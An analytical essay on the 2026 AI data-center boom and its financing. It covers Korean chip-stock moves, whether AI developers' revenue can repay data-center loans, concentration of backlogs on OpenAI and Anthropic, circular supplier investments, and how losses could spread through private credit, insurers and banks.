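The KOSPI fell 7.95% in the week to November 20 and closed at 4,869.96, its first close below 4,900 in about ten months. On November 23, it briefly traded below 4,600, according to 곽 (2026), in *코스피 5%대 급락, 4,600선도 내줘…매도 사이드카*. The next day it jumped after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. On November 25, it dropped 6.16% to 4,697.51 as investors worried about banks' lower price targets for the memory-chip makers and talk of new US tariffs. Samsung lost 9.87% that day and SK hynix 11.05%.

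Six days of gains followed. *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korea's exports, led by chips, doubled from a year earlier to a record of more than $121.6 billion in November. Foreign investors also came back, buying 6.1 trillion won of shares in four sessions, according to *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs* (Park, 2026). *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026) reports that the index reached 5,518.27 on December 3, up 17.5% from November 25. Individuals sold 2.4 trillion won of shares that day, so many of them used the recovery to get out.

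On Friday, December 4, the index rose almost 3% in early trading and then fell 5.01% to close at 5,241.55. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026) attributes the reversal to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue was falling short of its internal target for the quarter, and to investors taking profits after the rally. Foreigners sold a net 957.9 billion won, and the exchange triggered another sell-side sidecar at 2:43 p.m.

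The table follows the two memory makers' closing prices over the same period.

| Won per share | October 15 | November 25 | December 3 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 210,000 | 170,700 | 201,000 | 188,800 |
| SK hynix | 1,262,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,337,000 | 1,250,000 |

SK hynix was only 1% below its October 15 close on December 4, while Samsung was 10% below and the KOSPI 5.6% below.

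## Can AI revenue pay for the data centers?

South Korea's share index fell 5% on December 4, partly because of news that OpenAI's sales were below plan. Those sales mattered to investors because much of the money to repay data-center loans has to come from the people and businesses that buy AI services. In late 2026 those customers probably spent too little to repay even one year's construction, but their spending was growing so fast that it could catch up by 2030 if the growth lasted.

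### What a $100 billion project must earn

Take an illustrative project that costs $100 billion, which the owner borrows in full. It spends $60 billion on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings that last 20, and repays each loan in equal yearly installments over the life of what it bought. The installment is:

Yearly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the amount borrowed, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of years. Paying this amount each year for n years repays the loan, with interest on the remaining balance. At 7%, the chips cost $14.6 billion a year and the buildings $3.8 billion, for a total of $18.4 billion. The table shows how the total changes with the interest rate and the life of the chips.

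| Chip life | Yearly repayment at 7% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $26.6bn | $30.3bn |
| 5 years | $18.4bn | $22.0bn |
| 6 years | $16.4bn | $19.9bn |

The 7% rate is close to the rate Dina reported for CoreWeave's planned loan backed by customer contracts, and 12% is between that loan's rate and the yield on CoreWeave's junk bonds.

Chip life affects the project's annual cost more than the interest rate does, because most of each chip payment repays principal. Repaying $60 billion without interest would take $12 billion a year over five years, or $20 billion a year over three. With five-year chips, the interest rate would have to reach about 18% before the project cost as much per year as it does with three-year chips at 7%. Interest makes up much more of the payments on the buildings, which are financed over 20 years. Raising the rate from 7% to 12% increases those payments by 42%,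 compared with 14% for payments on five-year chips.

The 60–40 split may understate the owner's yearly bill. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts AI chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. At that share, the yearly bill at 7% is $21.4 billion if the equipment lasts five years and $32.4 billion if it lasts three, though some of the other equipment will outlast the chips.

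The formula also assumes that chips earn the same rent every year. If rents fall 20% a year as newer chips arrive, the $60 billion of chips must earn $21.1 billion in their first year, instead of $14.6 billion, to repay the same loan. An owner can avoid that risk by signing a customer for five years at a fixed price, as long as the customer can keep paying.

Only part of a data center's revenue is available to repay lenders. At CoreWeave's second-quarter margin of 59% before depreciation, a project needs $31 billion of revenue to have $18.4 billion left for repayment. CoreWeave rents most of its buildings, so a company that owns its buildings would probably have a somewhat higher margin.

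Only part of what customers pay AI developers goes to computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra. That was 58% of its revenue. At CoreWeave's margin, about $34 of every $100 from customers could then go toward repayment. At that rate, customers would have to spend about $54 billion a year on AI for every $100 billion project, or $78 billion if the chips last three years.

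### What customers paid in 2026

The table shows the two largest independent AI developers. The adjusted margin leaves out employees' stock pay and, at Anthropic, charges for donations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April–June | $6.7bn | $11.6bn |
| Revenue, July–September | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Adjusted operating margin, July–September | −109% | 15% |
| Operating loss, July–September | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
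| Latest annualized revenue | about $50bn (November) | about $81bn (October) |

OpenAI is private, so its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The loss in the table is larger because it includes $2.6 billion in stock pay, a figure from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). OpenAI therefore spent more than $2 for every dollar it took in.

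Anthropic was close to breaking even in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes had become more valuable, which accountants record as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

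Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, sometimes a single month, scaled up to a full year. The figures in the table's last row add up to $131 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that if a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion in September would have been about $70 billion, and the combined figure about $150 billion. The two companies recorded $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, which is equivalent to $108 billion a year.

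Either total is far above what most people expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counted $100 billion of combined annualized revenue by July, already more than the $90 billion expert forecasters had predicted for the end of the year.

Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter and then apparently stopped growing. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. OpenAI expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet,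 enough for almost three years at that rate.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole market. Forlini attributes the slowdown partly to a poorly received model and mentions strong competition from Anthropic and Google, so some customers may have switched. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blamed the slowdown on existing customers not spending more.

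#### Counting the same dollar twice

The large cloud companies earn much more. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Amazon Reports AWS Sales Grew 39% to $46 Billion in Third Quarter*, 2026). *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) puts Microsoft's Azure at $133 billion a year, or about $33 billion a quarter, and Google Cloud's growth at 103%. That growth implies quarterly revenue of about $31 billion for Google Cloud, up from $15.2 billion a year earlier. These businesses are also profitable. In the third quarter of 2025, operating income was about 35% of revenue at AWS and about 24% at Google Cloud.

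Adding the three units' combined $110 billion to the developers' $27 billion would overstate AI revenue. Much of the $110 billion comes from websites, databases and storage that have little to do with AI, and some of it is what the developers themselves pay for computing. When a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $58 for computing, the two companies report $158 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the AI industry.

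Industry totals can also count the same spending twice. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Synergy Research Group put cloud infrastructure spending at $168 billion for the quarter and now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest providers. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from other companies on that list.

A better measure is customers' total spending on AI services. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year.

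That would not pay for one year of construction. If $500 billion of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders planned for 2026 went into AI data centers, customers would have to spend about $270 billion a year for five years to cover it, based on the proportions above. Construction in later years would add to the bill. The comparison leaves out what Meta and Google earn by using AI to sell more advertising. That amount could be large, but outsiders can't separate it from the companies' other advertising sales.

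### How long do chips keep earning?

Owners can have reason to keep running a chip long after its rent stops covering the loan payments. Say an old chip rents for $2 an hour, power and upkeep cost 40 cents, and the loan payments come to $1.20. If the rent falls to $1, the owner will still run the chip because it earns 60 cents an hour after power and upkeep, but that covers only half of the loan payments. High usage is therefore weak evidence that chips earn enough for long enough to repay their loans, and the rental price of old chips is much better evidence.

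Company accounts don't settle whether the data centers are profitable, because each company chooses how many years to spread the cost of its equipment over. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five starting in January 2025, citing the pace of AI development. The same month, Meta lengthened its assumption for many servers to five and a half years. For $60 billion of chips, the yearly charge is $10 billion over six years and $20 billion over three, so an optimistic assumption can make a weak project look profitable for several years.

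Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two to three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

So far, rental prices contradict Burry's claim. Most of the chips that Oracle rented out again at higher prices in the summer of 2026 were at least four years old, so they had lasted more than three years.

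But that happened during a shortage. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes the three biggest cloud companies as short of capacity. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments and told investors that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Chips bought in 2026 will be four years old in 2030, when they will have to compete with newer chips from several years of much larger purchases.

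Data-center owners that rent out capacity on short contracts will be the first affected when a computing shortage ends. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated sites open. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

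A shortage of electricity could also shorten the time that chips stay in use. If a new chip does three times as much work with the same power, an owner that can't get more power may earn more by replacing a working old chip than by keeping it. The old chip could still earn money at another site, but only if that site had spare power.

### A few customers behind the backlog

When investors doubt demand, data-center builders cite their huge backlogs, but a large part of those backlogs comes from two AI developers. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog. Estimates commonly put OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog at about 45% as well. Together, these commitments would total close to $600 billion, while OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion.

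Anthropic has committed to spend even more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $121 billion of that is for Google's cloud, according to Rijo. Tully examined seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount, even if it has no use for the capacity.

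Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year over four and a quarter years, more than its annualized revenue in October. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, a little over twice the October level. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so it could well manage that, but if growth stopped in 2027 it would probably have to raise more money or renegotiate.

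Anthropic's own revenue comes from a much broader set of customers. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, including about 250 that had brought in more than $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. So many businesses probably wouldn't increase their spending that much on something they found useless. But most of them have been heavy users for only a year or so, and they could cut back faster than Anthropic can get out of a data-center contract.

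Concentration also means that market growth won't protect every lender. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, total spending on AI may keep rising while data centers leased to OpenAI lose their tenant. The owners could look for new tenants, and might have found them quickly in 2026, when computing power was so scarce.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

AI developers pay for some of their computing with money invested by the companies that sell it to them. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, $15 billion came from large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic had recently agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon. Amazon also agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion. OpenAI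 rents computing power from Amazon and runs many of its models on Nvidia's chips.

Critics call these deals circular because they can make demand look stronger than it is. If Amazon invests $5 billion in a developer that spends it all on Amazon's servers, Amazon gets its cash back and reports $5 billion of revenue. It also pays to run the servers and owns shares in the developer. The investment is a good one if the shares do well, but if they become worthless, Amazon has given away $5 billion of computing.

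Anthropic could pay for its computing without new investment. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing costs, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It has therefore kept most of the money its suppliers invested, which supports its commitments for later years.

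OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the quarter covered less than half of its costs, which were about $21 billion before stock-based pay, and investors covered the rest. Lenders to OpenAI's data-center landlords therefore depend on its future fundraising as well as its sales. Forlini notes that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in December, even after lowering its target valuation and the amount it wanted to raise.

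Guarantees can create the same dependence without any investment. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. Broadcom designs those chips with Google, so it earned money on the sale, but it will lose money if the customer can't pay. A fall in AI demand would reduce Broadcom's chip sales and require it to pay on the guarantee at the same time.

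### Do falling prices shrink the market?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. If developers passed on all the savings and customers kept doing the same tasks, revenue would fall by about 92% in a year. Use would have to grow about 13-fold to keep revenue level.

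Developers' actual prices have fallen much less. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. That was around 3% of the quarter's revenue, or roughly an eighth over a year at the same pace. The two measures differ because most customers move to newer models and give them harder work instead of continuing to buy last year's performance at this year's price.

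Cheaper AI also attracts more use. Dina lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons OpenAI's revenue jumped 50% in the third quarter, along with new models and a push into AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Use must have grown considerably faster than prices fell. But OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat for two months, so the cuts may have produced only a one-time increase in business.

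*How to argue with an AI booster*, by the technology critic Ed Zitron in Where's Your Ed At, argues that running AI has become more expensive because newer models use more tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write. If each token costs a tenth as much but a task takes 20 times as many, the task costs twice as much, which is bad for a developer that charges a fixed monthly fee.

Data-center owners sell computing time, so they benefit when a task uses more of it and keeps more chips in use. The risk for them is that the computing needed per task falls without a matching rise in the number of tasks. That would happen if models stopped improving, because customers would have no newer model to move to and rivals would keep making the existing ones cheaper.

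### How much revenue would be enough?

Published estimates of the revenue needed to pay for AI data centers differ by a factor of three. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia made one of the best known in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips were about half of a data center's cost. He doubled the result again, to $600 billion, so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin. His method leaves out interest and how long the chips last.

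JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that the AI industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on its investments through 2030. That September, the consulting firm Bain had estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion a year by 2030. Bain assumed that companies would spend $500 billion a year on data centers and need about four times that in revenue, the ratio in the cloud business so far. It expected a shortfall of $800 billion.

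Gartner estimated that large AI companies would need close to $7 trillion in AI revenue through 2029, including nearly $2 trillion in 2029 alone. To match their past returns, they would need about $8.2 trillion.

| Estimate | Revenue needed per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn, 2024 | $600bn | Four times Nvidia's sales |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | $650bn | 10% return on investments through 2030 |
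| Bain, 2025 | $2,000bn by 2030 | Four times yearly capital spending |
| Gartner | nearly $2,000bn by 2029 | Cumulative revenue of $7 trillion |

If companies spend $500 billion a year on AI data centers from 2026 to 2030, they will owe about $460 billion in repayments in 2030, assuming a 7% rate and chips that last five years, as in the illustrative project. If a third of customers' spending is available for repayment, customers would have to spend about $1.3 trillion that year, which is between these figures. Bain's figure for the same level of construction is higher because it assumes that only a quarter of revenue goes into building.

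If chips lasted three years instead of five, the yearly bill would hardly change, because owners would be repaying only the last three years' purchases at any time. But they would have only three-fifths as many working chips, so each would have to bring in nearly 60% more revenue.

Optimists base their case mainly on growth. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues in *AI will supercharge modelbusters* that AI products spread quickly because customers get far more value from them than they pay for. It calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together added almost half as much revenue in 2025 as all listed software companies, excluding the seven biggest technology companies. The next table starts from a $200 billion market in 2026.

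| Yearly growth | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 30% | $570bn |
| 60% | $1,310bn |
| 100% | $3,200bn |

The disagreement is mainly about how fast revenue will grow. Raising the assumed annual growth rate from 30% to 100% multiplies 2030 revenue by more than five. By comparison, raising the interest rate from 7% to 12% increases the revenue required from $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and assuming that half of customers' spending goes toward repayment instead of a third lowers it to about $0.9 trillion. Chip life also depends partly on growth, because old chips keep their value only while customers want more computing than new chips can supply.

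Revenue growth of 60% a year would be a sharp slowdown for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined revenue grew more than fivefold in the year to the third quarter. But that rate gets harder to sustain as the market gets bigger. In 2030 alone, customers would have to add almost $500 billion to their yearly spending, bringing it to $1.3 trillion. That total may seem implausible, since it is about what the world spent on all software in 2025, by Gartner's estimate. But it is only about 2% of what the world pays in wages, which would seem a modest share if AI can do a good part of people's work.

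Epoch AI describes the same uncertainty in terms of how new technology spreads. If each improvement in AI opens up new uses that take years to spread, revenue can keep climbing as long as models keep improving. If demand for advanced AI levels off, better models will only replace older ones. Two years of very fast growth fit the first possibility better, while OpenAI's flat autumn is slight evidence for the second.

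AI could grow 30% a year into a $570 billion industry, one of the world's largest, and still fail to repay what companies borrowed to build it. The losses would then fall mainly on lenders to neoclouds and single projects, because those borrowers have no other profits to draw on.

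## Could losses on AI debt spread through the financial system, and would governments step in?

Losses at lenders to neoclouds and individual data centers could hurt people with no stake in AI if those lenders have borrowed heavily themselves or respond by lending less to everyone. Officials at the main international institutions think most banks could cope. They worry more about the investment funds and insurers that hold much of the riskier debt.

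### Who holds the debt?

Figures for holders of AI debt are much rougher than those for borrowers, because private lenders rarely report which data centers they have financed.

The safest large part of AI debt is the bonds that hyperscalers sell to the public. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund, puts the hyperscalers' share at 10%, up from less than 1% two years earlier. The Federal Reserve's figure of 31% is higher partly because it leaves out bonds issued by banks.

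Insurers, pension funds and bond funds are the usual buyers of AI debt, often on behalf of people saving for retirement. A fund that tracks a bond index has to buy more from the companies that borrow most, so its savers lend more to AI companies without choosing to. FXStreet (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found a handful of hyperscalers and data-center deals account for a very large share of new investment-grade debt, after adjusting for the bonds' maturities.

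Long-term bonds lose more value than short-term ones when yields rise. If yields rise from 6.7% to 7.7%, a five-year bond with a 6.7% coupon loses about 4% of its price, and a 30-year bond with the same coupon loses about 12%. An insurer can therefore lose a lot on a hyperscaler's bonds even if the hyperscaler never misses a payment.

Private credit funds hold more of the risky debt, and pension funds and insurers supply much of their money. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a summary of the IMF's October report on financial stability, notes that pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell and rely more heavily on the same asset managers. If those managers' loans go bad, many institutions may have to sell their other investments at the same time. European savers have some exposure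 too. In May the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that the region's financial system could be at risk if its exposure to North American private credit grew (Ara, 2026).

Banks lend directly to some builders and also to the funds. The IMF estimated in October 2025 that American and European banks had $4.5 trillion of exposure to hedge funds, private credit funds and other nonbank institutions, about 9% of their loans. At several banks this exposure exceeded Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first, according to GlobalCapital's *Non-bank lenders raise ‘spectre’ of risk to stability, warns IMF*. Nobody knows how much of the $4.5 trillion depends on AI, though most of it surely doesn't.

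| Holder | Typical AI debt | Who takes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bond funds | Hyperscalers' bonds, some junk bonds | Savers, as soon as prices fall |
| Life insurers | Long bonds, private loans | The insurer's shareholders, then policyholders |
| Pension funds | Long bonds, stakes in private credit funds | Employers and members |
| Private credit funds | Loans to single projects and neoclouds | The fund's investors, then banks that lent to it |
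| Banks | Construction loans, credit lines to funds | Shareholders, then the bank's own lenders |

A lender can also be less diversified than it looks. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, calls this "different deals, same customer". Imagine an insurer with loans to ten data centers, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of at least five that year is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten data centers depend on one tenant and default together, it is 1 in 20. OpenAI and Anthropic account for so much of the industry's promised future revenue that many separate loans probably depend on one or the other.

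### From an unpaid lease to a bank

A hypothetical data center costs $1 billion. The developer puts in $200 million and private credit funds lend the other $800 million at 8%, so interest comes to $64 million a year. An AI company leases the building for $90 million a year and then stops paying.

If a stronger company has guaranteed the lease, that company pays and the lenders lose nothing. Google has guaranteed leases on Anthropic's data center in Kentucky. Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, points out that a guarantor can also secure rights to the computing capacity. Google could then use the building itself, so the guarantee would cost it less than it seems, unless Google already has too much capacity.

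Without a guarantor, the developer's project company soon runs out of cash and misses a loan payment. The lenders take the building, but the best new tenant offers only $54 million a year, so they sell it for $600 million. The developer loses its $200 million, and the lenders lose $200 million, a quarter of what they lent.

One of the lenders is a fund with $10 billion of loans, $2 billion of them to data centers. It got $6 billion from investors and borrowed $4 billion from banks. It made half of the bad loan, so it loses $100 million, or 1.7% of its investors' money. Even if all its data-center loans lost the same percentage, it would lose $500 million, about 8% of its investors' money. The banks would still have $9.5 billion of loans securing the $4 billion they are owed.

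Ordinary losses on data centers would therefore rarely reach the banks. But recoveries could be worse than in this example if the same building had been pledged to more than one lender. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned about "risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If two lenders had each lent $800 million against the $600 million building, together they would recover 37.5% of their money instead of 75%.

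A shortage of cash could spread trouble further than the losses do. Vamvakidis and Wu explain that direct-lending funds have promised companies further loans on demand, and that companies are likely to ask for the money when credit gets tight. If companies drew $500 million from the fund in the example just as nervous investors asked for 5% of their remaining $5.5 billion, or $275 million, the fund would need $475 million more than the $300 million it has in cash. It could borrow more from its banks, which would then have more at risk in a weaker fund, or it could refuse to make new loans, including to borrowers that have nothing to do with AI, such as a hospital or a furniture maker.

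Funds can also limit withdrawals. The New Arab reports that Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR had all done so at private credit funds by the spring of 2026. A limit gives a fund time to avoid selling loans cheaply, but it can also persuade investors in other funds to get out early. Before the October sell-off, the IMF thought the trouble might have a "contained systemic impact".

Officials are fairly calm about banks, and rough arithmetic suggests why. If banks lost 5% of what they had lent to nonbanks, they would lose $225 billion, or 0.45% of all their loans. A bank whose exposure to nonbanks equaled its Tier 1 capital would lose 5% of that capital, which a healthy bank earns in about six months. Banks would probably lose less on AI alone, because fund investors would take most of those losses first. But a few banks could be much more exposed than average, and a recession would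 cause losses on other loans at the same time.

### Falling shares and the wider economy

A fall in share prices can cause that recession even if AI companies keep paying their lenders, because people who feel poorer spend less. Economists commonly estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar they lose on shares.

Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the third week of November, Morningstar reports. If American households had permanently lost $3 trillion of that, they would have spent about $90 billion less a year, or 0.3% of the country's output. Prices partly recovered the next week, so the real effect was probably smaller. A $20 trillion loss would cut spending by $600 billion a year, or around 2% of output. In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated a similar hit to growth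 from a loss of about that size, which she used to illustrate a crash on the scale of the one in 2000.

Business investment would fall too. The four largest spenders planned to invest about $730 billion in 2026, so a one-third cut would remove more than $240 billion of orders. Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear some of that loss, because much of the money goes to them. Georgieva notes that the boom has lifted growth especially in the United States and in the Asian countries that supply the hardware. The BIS warned in June that disappointing returns could make lenders pull back and turn the boom into "a protracted investment bust".

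Workers who lose their jobs miss payments on mortgages and car loans, so a bank with no AI loans could still lose money. Such losses are probably a bigger danger to banks than defaults on data centers, because banks have lent much more to households and ordinary companies than to AI.

Investors' own borrowing could speed up the fall. Hedge funds' total positions in shares and investors' margin loans together equal about 15% of the yearly output of advanced economies, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). A fund that loses money on chip stocks may have to repay loans by selling whatever it can, including government bonds. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the autumn's share price moves larger by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets suffered little. It thought a worse shock could force global investors to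 sell government bonds as well.

The Bank of England suspects that heavy borrowing by AI companies pushes up interest rates worldwide. If an AI bust ended that borrowing, home buyers and governments might be able to borrow more cheaply. That would soften a recession but wouldn't prevent one if lenders had become afraid to lend.

### What the official warnings amount to

Officials became more worried during 2026. In April the IMF (2026) thought that if war in the Middle East slowed AI investment, the impact on financial stability would be modest. In its October report, it listed an AI correction as one of its three main risks, alongside cyberattacks and a sharp rise in government bond yields. It published the report in Bangkok on October 13, hours before markets opened in New York, and CoreWeave's bonds began to fall that day. The report may have made investors more nervous, but it can't explain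 the earlier fall in chip stocks.

The IMF had reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023 in which investors, led by hyperscalers, financed weaker AI companies that had promised to buy from them.

| Part of the 14 deals | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equity invested | about $300bn |
| Debt | $650bn |
| Future revenue promised in return | $1.4tn |

The companies that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, and a handful of companies account for most of the total. The IMF calls it "wrong-way risk" when a backer's investments lose value just as the sales it expected in return come into doubt. Jason Wu, who works on financial stability at the IMF, called this a "triple whammy" because the debt would lose value too.

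Georgieva wrote two days later that in a severe case "the losses could spread around the world", since foreigners own so many AI assets. According to 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the IMF thought the three risks would not necessarily threaten stability by themselves, but could do so if borrowing and other market weaknesses made them worse. At the same meetings, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3.1%.

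Banks did slightly worse in the IMF's latest stress test, which estimates how much capital they would have left after a severe recession. Banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers a general recession, so it doesn't measure how much damage AI losses alone would do.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). The Bank put the debts and commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at just over $4 trillion. That total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential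 Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

The $4 trillion is a total of future payments, not an estimate of losses. It is roughly five times the $770 billion of operating cash that analysts had expected hyperscalers to generate in 2026, but many of the payments are spread over 15 years or more. Companies that generate that much cash can carry large obligations. These obligations are more worrying if AI revenue disappoints, because the companies would still owe most of the money.

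The Bank kept its benchmark for major British banks' capital at 13% of their risk-weighted assets, though it planned to lower some capital floors, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Its officials evidently didn't think AI debt required a general increase in bank capital. In December 2025 the Bank had started a separate exercise with private credit firms, investors and banks to test how they would react to a severe shock, and it planned to publish the results in early 2027. Those results should be more informative about AI debt than a test of banks alone, since the exercise covers the funds that hold the riskier loans.

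The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), also from November, takes a similar view of euro-area banks. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that they had ample capital and no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but could suffer through their strong links with nonbanks. He also thought circular deals made it hard to judge real demand for AI. The BIS's annual report, *Progress and peril*, had already recommended strengthening financial stability outside the banking system as one of its main priorities.

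These institutions warn about many dangers that never materialize, and they get more blame for missing a crisis than for raising a false alarm. Their agreement is still informative because they can see confidential bank data. They know less about private credit, so their reassurance about banks is better evidence than their silence or guesses about private credit funds would be.

### Is AI "too big to fail"?

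The phrase "too big to fail" originally described banks whose collapse would do so much harm that governments felt forced to rescue them. Applied to AI, it can mean that a collapse would be very damaging, or that taxpayers would end up paying to prevent it. The expected damage alone doesn't determine whether taxpayers would pay, since governments have let large companies go bankrupt and have rescued some whose failure would have done limited harm.

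Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, went furthest in September 2026, when he told CNBC that the only way to deal with the AI labs' liabilities was to ask the government to "nationalise us, please". On October 23, soon after the sell-off, Feeley (2026) extended the argument to data-center debt in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*. The title refers to the mortgage company that Congress created and the government took over in 2008. Feeley argues that private lenders have accepted collateral that loses value quickly and that the federal government will end up with the risk.

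The comparison has a serious weakness. Investors lent to Fannie Mae at rates close to the government's own because they assumed the government stood behind it, but CoreWeave's unsecured lenders were demanding about 15%.

Others expect a rescue and oppose it. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warned conservative readers of a possible taxpayer bailout in 2027. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urged Democrats in August to refuse to bail out the industry. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants officials to prepare for requests before a crash, when it is easier to say no. Together these warnings suggest that a direct rescue would have opponents in both parties, but they are not evidence that the government has planned one.

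Some writers already use "bailout" for help that involves no public money. *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin and Karlsson, 2026) applies the term to a bill that would remove environmental laws requiring public input on new data centers. The bill could speed up construction, but it wouldn't repay any lender and might encourage more borrowing.

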